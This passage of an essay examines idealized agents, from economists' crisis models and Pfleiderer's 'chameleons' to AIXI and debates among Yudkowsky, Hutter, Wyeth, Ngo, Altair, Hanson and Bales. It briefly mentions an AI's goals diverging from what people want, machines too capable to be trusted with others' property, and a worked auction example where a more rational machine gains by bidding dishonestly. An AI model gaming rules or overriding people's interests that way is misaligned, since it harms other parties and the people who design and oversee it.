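Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide provided better evidence for the defense in 2015. They took a model like Smets and Wouters's and added a description of credit markets that other economists had published in 1999. Given the jump in borrowing costs in late 2008, the extended model predicted both the sharp recession and the mild fall in inflation that followed. Economists therefore had the needed description of credit markets before the crisis, but many of the models that central banks relied on did not include it.

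Alexiou sees such crises as evidence against rational utility maximization, and cites Robert Shiller's view that overconfidence and imitation caused the housing bubble. Both may well have contributed, but the bank in the example behaves sensibly at every step, and Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that rational depositors can cause a bank run. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw does best to withdraw first. The crisis is strong evidence against leaving banks out of a model, but weaker evidence against homo economicus, because rational agents could have caused much of the damage.

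### Critical assumptions and chameleons

In *Economics Rules* (2015), Dani Rodrik calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. Whether an assumption is critical therefore depends on the question, as in Friedman's example of cigarette makers. A tax raises the price whether or not the firms compete, so perfect competition is not critical for that prediction, but it is for predicting the effect of a price ceiling. If costs rise with output, a ceiling below the market price makes competitive firms produce less. The monopolist in the earlier example, however, charges 60 and sells 40 units, and a ceiling of 50 would make it sell 50 units. It could no longer raise the price by holding back output, and each unit would still bring in more than it costs, so it would sell to everyone who will pay 50. For the same reason, a rise in demand under price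 controls could have led cigarette makers to produce more.

Rodrik sees economics as a collection of models, each suited to certain conditions, and blames many of its failures on economists who mistook one model for the only one. The test for critical assumptions helps economists choose between models, but they have to think of a more realistic assumption before they can try it. A forecaster who never considered adding banks to a model could have relaxed every other assumption and found nothing wrong.

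Paul Pfleiderer's "Chameleons" (2014) describes how a model can escape such checks. An economist proves a result under special assumptions, and someone then uses it to recommend a policy. If a critic says the assumptions are false, the model's defenders reply that it is only a model and that all models simplify. Once the critic has gone, they go back to using it to recommend the policy. One of Pfleiderer's examples is "Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks", by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz. In their model, investors pay extra for safe and easily sold debt, and banks can manage their risks well enough to make their debt safe, so banks should borrow heavily. The result may help explain why banks borrow more than other firms, but before relying on it, a regulator would need to know whether real banks can keep their debt safe, and in 2008 many could not.

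Pfleiderer also pointed out that a skilled theorist can usually find assumptions that lead to a desired conclusion. He wanted economists to check a model's assumptions against what they already know about the world before using it for policy. Friedman would have waited to see whether the model's predictions held, but a regulator who waits to test predictions about bank safety risks a banking crisis.

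### Defenses of an idealized agent

These defenses all apply to any agent that supposedly chooses the best action, whether it is a person, a firm, an animal or a machine.

| Defense | When it holds up | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real agents act as if they were ideal | Something has corrected their mistakes, in conditions like the present ones | Conditions are new, or mistakes have had no consequences |
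| The agent has a goal that the model left out | Someone can measure the goal without relying on the behavior it is supposed to explain | The behavior is the only evidence of the goal |
| The model was never meant for this case | Its users knew the limit beforehand and can tell when they have reached it | Someone announces the limit after a failure |
| There is no better model | Someone has to make a forecast and needs a starting point | The forecast is an argument for taking a large risk |
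| The false assumption makes no difference | Someone has relaxed it and reached the same conclusion on the same question | Someone has checked it only for a different question |

The first defense is the most important for agents that learn, and its reliability depends on how often they get feedback. A billiard player sees the result of every shot within seconds and may play thousands in a year. A bank may go decades without a severe crisis, and in the meantime a bank that borrows too much may earn more than a careful one and outcompete it. A bank's survival through such a period is therefore no evidence that it would choose well in a crisis.

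## How AI researchers have used and judged AIXI as an ideal

Nobody can run AIXI, so it has no track record like that of a firm or a billiard player. Its defenders therefore claim that it makes certain questions clearer, and rarely that real machines act as if they were AIXI. To explain how AIXI clarifies these questions, they usually compare it with something in physics, mathematics or economics. Hutter wrote in 2012 that the theory had already contributed to many theoretical, philosophical and practical questions about AI.

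### The rolling sphere and the chess machine

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) called AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory". No real ball is a perfect sphere, but in his view someone who can't picture a perfect sphere won't understand the more complicated cases. He calls this approach unbounded analysis, which means asking how a program would behave with far more computing power than any physical machine could supply.

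His main example is chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by following every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game. The search is finite because a game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The sixteen pawns can make at most 96 moves, and there can be at most 30 captures, so no game can last more than 6,350 moves. Shannon then described a practical version that looks only a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions, for instance by counting pieces. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

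In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly argued that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows from the one before, whereas nothing in a chess position determines what the opponent will do next. Yudkowsky thinks Poe identified what makes chess hard for a computer but was still completely wrong about machines. A search can deal with an unpredictable opponent by considering every reply.

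Shannon could not build a perfect chess player, but he could state a program for one. Yudkowsky argues that people who cannot state a program that would solve a problem, even for an imaginary computer of any size, do not yet understand the problem. For example, a programmer told to make a chess program pick the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" would find that the phrase doesn't specify what to calculate.

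Yudkowsky credits Hutter with the first complete specification of a general agent that has unlimited computing power and is separate from its environment. He also says AIXI made a danger precise. Because its formula states exactly what the agent pursues, researchers could show in full detail for the first time how an agent's goal differed from what people want.

### Cannonballs and residual terms

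Yudkowsky uses a second physical comparison to discuss a problem that AIXI leaves out, which is how an agent could build a successor that keeps its goals. He likens work on a simple version of this problem to firing a cannonball around a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. At 7.9 kilometers per second, the ball falls 4.9 meters in its first second, and the ground curves away by the same amount, so the ball never lands. Air resistance would prevent this on the real Earth, but the example explains how anything can stay in orbit. It is also nearly true of satellites, which fly where there is hardly any air.

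Yudkowsky warns that such an analysis can simplify away the confusing part of a problem. For example, an agent could easily decide whether to approve a successor if it could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do. But an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so by this method it could never approve a successor as capable as itself. In his experience, one sign of this mistake is that the paper was too easy to write. He recommends saying exactly what the assumption removed and requiring the next attempt to deal with it.

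People can also hide the confusing part of a problem in a residual term. To make AIXI account for its own hardware, someone might add a term for the expected value of "all effects on the agent's own processing" to its formula. But nobody knows how to calculate that term, so adding it only labels the problem. Physicists, by contrast, could use measurements to work out the values of van der Waals's corrections for the size and attraction of molecules, then use those values to predict something else.

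AIXI is harder to adapt to realistic cases than the idealized rolling sphere. To describe a real ball, a physicist can add rolling resistance and keep the rest of the theory. AIXI's definition assumes that the agent is separate from its environment, so it stops working when a researcher drops that assumption to study an embedded agent. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a solution for that case, even with unlimited computing power.

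### Whether the chess comparison holds

A large enough computer would finish Shannon's chess search and then play perfectly, but no computer could finish evaluating AIXI's equation. Shannon's program is more like AIXItl, which a large finite computer could run, though the chess search has none of the gaps that Hutter listed for AIXItl.

Shannon's unbounded solution also gave programmers a standard for checking their shortcuts. Alpha-beta pruning, one of the ideas behind Deep Blue, skips any line of play that cannot affect the choice of move. With 35 legal moves at each turn, a full search four turns ahead examines about 1.5 million final positions. With the moves in the best order, alpha-beta examines only 2,449 of them and provably gives the same answer. Programmers have also computed perfect play for endings with up to seven pieces, so they can count a program's mistakes there. Researchers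 can do something similar for prediction with context trees, but not with AIXI's full set of hypotheses.

The chess example therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that a formal specification can remove confusion. It is much weaker evidence that a practical version will follow within 47 years, or at all.

In the discussion under *Embedded World-Models*, a 2018 essay by Demski and Garrabrant, one commenter objected to calling good practical programs approximations to an ideal like AIXI. Such an ideal searches through all practical strategies and follows the best, while a real program is just one of those strategies. Someone who consulted every possible chess player and gave more weight to the successful ones would play much like a champion. But that doesn't explain why the champion plays well, because the champion doesn't consult anyone.

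Another commenter replied that Shannon's full search is also impractical, yet a short search plus a rough score for the final positions works well. The objector answered that there are many ways to cut a perfect procedure short, and the perfect procedure doesn't show which of them will work. He compared them with the different series that add up to π. Two of these are

$$4\left(1-\frac13+\frac15-\cdots\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{12}\left(1-\frac{1}{3\cdot3}+\frac{1}{5\cdot3^2}-\cdots\right)$$

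After five terms, two series for pi give 3.34 and 3.1426. Both are truncated versions of the same ideal, so the ideal cannot explain why the second is so much more accurate.

An ideal can still help engineers find faults, even though the objector is right about explanation. A third commenter described software that tracks a moving depth camera by assuming that successive images differ mainly by simple transformations, such as shifts and rotations. When the software fails, its programmers can first check the assumptions they made to simplify the exact problem. This works only if they derived their program from the ideal. Veness and his colleagues derived theirs from AIXI, but the developers of language models did not.

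### The comparison with thermodynamics

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 to examine how AI might develop beyond human level. Forecasters can extrapolate from present systems, though later systems may be quite different, or they can reason down from a theoretical limit. The researchers call AIXI the best understood such limit. They put it at the end of a scale that runs from a machine about as capable as one person to a superintelligence that outperforms tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. Hutter and Wyeth co-wrote the paper, so its endorsement of AIXI is not independent.

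They nevertheless acknowledge that AIXI is incomputable, depends on a universal machine and cannot represent other AIXIs. They add that practical algorithms based on it remain elusive and that recent progress in AI arguably owes little to the theory. Its average over all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure for systems that people want to use in this one. They think engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone has connected the theory to practice.

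Some AI researchers suggest that AIXI may be like thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a design for a combustion engine. Steam engines were already over a century old when Carnot described his ideal engine, and engineers today are likewise building AI systems without much help from AIXI.

But engineers did learn from thermodynamics what to change. Carnot's formula implies that a hotter source allows higher efficiency. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine that followed Carnot's cycle. He had to abandon the exact cycle, which needed enormous pressures, but the engine he demonstrated in 1897 turned about 26 percent of its fuel's heat into work, a much higher share than the steam engines of the time achieved.

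Genewein and colleagues draw similar advice from AIXI, which is to train a predictor on data from as many sources as possible and then add explicit planning. The advice is sensible, but developers were already following much of it for other reasons. Genewein and colleagues say their case for taking present methods all the way to superintelligence is neither complete nor conclusive.

### Misreadings by critics and defenders

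*From AGI to ASI* also corrects an unfair comparison between AIXI and trained language models. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without data, while a language model has already learned from a large part of the internet. If a model can name the capital of Peru and AIXI, having received no data about Peru, cannot, that doesn't show that the model learns better. Genewein and colleagues say that researchers should either compare AIXI with the model's architecture and training method or give AIXI the same training data.

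Other people apply guarantees about prediction to action. An AIXI specialist, responding to a critic's argument about self-destruction, complained that the critic was applying guarantees for Solomonoff induction to AIXI. AIXI's defenders have also claimed too much. Hutter argued in 2003 that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but AIXI depends on a choice of universal machine, and no choice is unbiased. Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that their results undermined all existing claims that AIXI is optimal.

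Critics described the same failures of AIXI for years without proving them, which is why Wyeth and Hutter tried to state them formally. Wyeth had once promised rebuttals to nearly all criticisms of AIXI. He later called that a drastic overstatement and said many of the criticisms were roughly correct but not formal enough. He thinks researchers should use each failure as a starting point for a theorem, as complexity theorists do with obstacles in their own field.

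One of Wyeth's examples is the objection that AIXI could not bargain with an opponent who reads its code. He answers that AIXI has no code, because no program computes it, so the objection can only be about a particular approximation such as AIXItl. This is correct, but any real machine will have code, so the objection could still matter to the people building one. Wyeth also accepts that the original AIXI is no guide to machines that improve themselves.

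### Theory without experiments

AIXI belongs to the wider field of agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical account of what agents are. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) gives his reasons for working in this field without doing experiments. Chemists needed data because everyday observation could not show which theory of matter was true. Altair thinks AI researchers, by contrast, already know the basic rules, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to know what follows from them. He adds that the machines that worry him do not exist yet, and that building one as a test would be too dangerous.

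His model is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. He also mentions cosmologists, who cannot run experiments on the origin of the universe, and nuclear physicists, whose first reactions and explosions mostly went as planned.

One reader of the post replied that most mathematics never has a practical use, and that people remember Einstein's confidence in an untested theory because the theory turned out to be right. Humans are agents of a sort, and researchers can test existing AI models cheaply. If a theory of agents yields no conclusions about humans or existing models, he saw no reason to expect it to work for the first dangerous machine. He also suggested that computation might be unusual in having such a neat theory.

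Another reader defended pure thought with examples from Galileo, Einstein and Turing, and pointed out that most experiments lead nowhere either. The critic answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them. Altair then narrowed his claim, explaining that he does not run code but does take reality into account. He added that after a little over three years he did not yet have a theory definite enough to test.

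Another commenter compared agent foundations with string theory, which physicists cannot test directly because it concerns extremely small distances and the very early universe. He thought agent foundations researchers avoid tests in a similar way, by studying idealized superintelligences. Altair replied that he wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about present and near-future systems. The commenter asked for an example of such a prediction. Someone else said he had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of random programs without special training, and apparently they are. This was a real prediction, though "reasonably good" is an easy standard to meet.

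Altair's nuclear example supports his critics' view more than his own. Before the first reactor ran in 1942, Enrico Fermi's group had built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite to measure how neutrons behaved in them. The calculations worked the first time because they used those measurements.

Turing is a better precedent, although, as another reader recalled, he was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, not to build better computers. Hutter has also compared his theory to the universal Turing machine, which cannot exist because it has unlimited memory. But any calculation that finishes uses only a finite part of that memory, so an ordinary computer with enough memory gets exactly the same answer as the ideal machine. No finite computer can match AIXI in this way.

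### Ngo and Wyeth on what intelligence is like

People already disagreed about whether agents can have a neat theory in 2018, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo described an outlook he called realism about rationality. *Something like realism about rationality* quotes his definition, "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can calculate momentum from mass and velocity and prove theorems about it. Biologists need the idea of fitness, but they have no equation that calculates an organism's fitness from simpler traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo doubted that intelligence would turn out to be like momentum.

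Biologists can still do exact mathematics with fitness once they have measured it. If bacteria with a certain gene leave 1 percent more descendants per generation than the rest, the gene will spread from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 920 generations, whatever the reason for the advantage. If intelligence is like fitness, AI researchers might still build a useful theory by measuring how well a system achieves its goals and reasoning from there, without a formula that derives its performance from its design.

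Ngo later said, in the discussion of Altair's post, that he now held a view very close to the realism he had once criticized, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. But he does not think AIXI is the right theory for realistic agents, even those much more capable than humans. He prefers to model an agent as a coalition of simpler parts that understand the world in different terms.

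Ngo explains the difference with the chess program Stockfish, which will play a move that violates every rule of thumb because it has calculated the consequences far ahead. He expects AIXI to become relevant only when machines can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess. Until then, an agent with a clever, complicated plan would benefit from listening to a part of itself that cannot follow the plan but has seen similar ones fail.

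Wyeth asked what would hold such a coalition together. Its parts might bargain, but they could also pick a leader at random, and the agent would then maximize a single utility function. Ngo replied that the parts can do better by compromising. If each of two parts values its own plan at 10, the other's plan at 0 and a compromise at 7, a random leader gives each of them 5 on average, so both prefer the compromise. Ngo conceded that his idea needs much more mathematics before it becomes a theory.

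Wyeth also softened his position later, becoming less confident that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about ever has a true hypothesis, which the theorems about AIXI's learning assume. He now doubts that Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent updates the probabilities of a fixed set of hypotheses, is a complete theory of intelligence. He still favors it where researchers can write down a set of hypotheses that includes a true one, and he remains unconvinced by coalitions.

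### Machina economicus

In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that the agents in the economist Robin Hanson's models were black boxes, much like humans but cheaper and more numerous. Hanson found this odd, because people usually complain that economists' agents are not human enough. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* he answered that economists assume selfish, all-knowing people for the same reason that physicists assume frictionless surfaces. He argued that every usable model contains false assumptions, and that modelers should ask which of them would mislead most in a given case. To a first approximation, he wrote, economists cannot tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs.

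Hanson listed some differences that a better model would include. AIs could copy themselves, keep backups, run at different speeds and reveal the contents of their minds to prove that they will keep a promise. Copying alone can reverse the usual rise in wages when demand for a skill grows, which normally happens because people with the skill are scarce. If an AI with that skill costs $2 an hour to run and earns $30, its owners will keep adding copies until the wage is close to $2.

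Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most about selfishness. Yudkowsky thought that an economy of truly selfish people would collapse or need vastly more policing, while Hanson thought it would need only somewhat more. But economists' simple models usually assume that someone enforces every deal perfectly, which is hard to take for granted if some of the parties are much more capable than the police. One of Hanson's readers similarly objected that people could not count on machines that capable to respect their property.

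Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, were more optimistic about using economic theory. They described AI researchers as trying to build a synthetic homo economicus, which they named machina economicus. They suggested that theories of market design might fit AIs better than they fit people, since AIs may come closer to the rationality those theories assume.

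In an interview for *How artificial intelligence is changing economic theory* (Burrows, 2015), David Parkes gave online advertising as an example. By the revelation principle in economics, market designers can consider only markets in which traders do best by reporting their preferences honestly. An auction for one advertising space can charge the highest bidder the second-highest bid. Bidders who offer less than the space is worth to them then never lower the price they would pay, but they may lose the auction.

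Under some rules, though, an advertiser can gain by bidding dishonestly, and a more rational machine would notice this sooner. Suppose two ad spaces bring 200 and 199 clicks, and each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If all bid honestly, the first advertiser gains 200 × (10 − 4) = $1,200. If it bids $3 instead, it takes the second space and gains 199 × (10 − 2) = $1,592.

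Parkes did not expect machines to become perfectly rational. His best example was a two-player form of poker that researchers effectively solved in 2015. Even the best possible opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of the main forced bet per hand against their program. AIXI lacks this kind of measured distance from an ideal, but obtaining it took decades of research on one small game. Parkes thought that machina economicus might need its own economic theories.

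Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes one candidate. An agent starts with habits, represented by a probability for each option, and can change those probabilities only up to a limit B, which stands for its computing resources:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)\le B$$

Here p₀ is the agent's starting probabilities, p is its final ones, and D_KL measures the change in bits. If an agent starts out indifferent between two options, a limit B of 0.1 bits lets it choose the better one 68 percent of the time. Half a bit raises this to 89 percent, and with one bit the agent can always choose the better option, as homo economicus does. B measures how far the agent's probabilities move, not how much work it takes to find the right choice, so it falls short of being the control parameter that the other models lack. For example, deciding whether a number is prime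 moves the agent by at most one bit, whether the number is 7 or a huge one that takes far more work to check.

### Whether advanced AI must maximize expected utility

Some AI safety researchers have argued that machines will become like homo economicus whether or not anyone intends it. They say that an agent that does not maximize expected utility will accept some series of trades certain to leave it worse off. They expect developers to train such weaknesses out of advanced AI, and conclude that it will maximize expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales argues that every step of this reasoning fails.

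The standard theorem requires four conditions on preferences. Violating any of three of them has been shown to expose an agent to a certain loss, but no one has shown this for the fourth, which requires that some mixture of a better and a worse gamble be as good as one in between. An agent that violates this condition might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of a disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one in a billion risk. That may be unwise, but the agent has not made a series of trades that is sure to lose.

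Competition will not necessarily remove the other weaknesses either. Suppose three directors vote on factory sites X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many companies have boards with such circular preferences and do well, presumably because few people can exploit them. Swindlers more often rely on false information, which also works on agents with perfectly consistent preferences. Making a machine consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on making it better at something else.

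Bales also argues that the conclusion would be empty even if it were true, because any behavior fits some utility function, just as any voter turnout fits some assumed sense of duty. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may not have circular preferences if it wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. Researchers therefore need independent evidence of what the machine wants.

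He thinks a weaker argument still holds, that competition may push AI systems toward consistent choices, especially in common situations where someone could exploit inconsistency. He recommends using several models together, including game theory and looser ideas of goal-seeking, and treating each as a small piece of evidence. He later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*.

AIXI avoids part of this emptiness because its definition fixes its utility function as total reward. But Bales notes that even with a fixed utility function, the theory is empty if the probabilities can be chosen freely. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, for instance, can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. Someone who knows that an agent is AIXI, but not which machine defines its prior, can therefore predict very little about its behavior.
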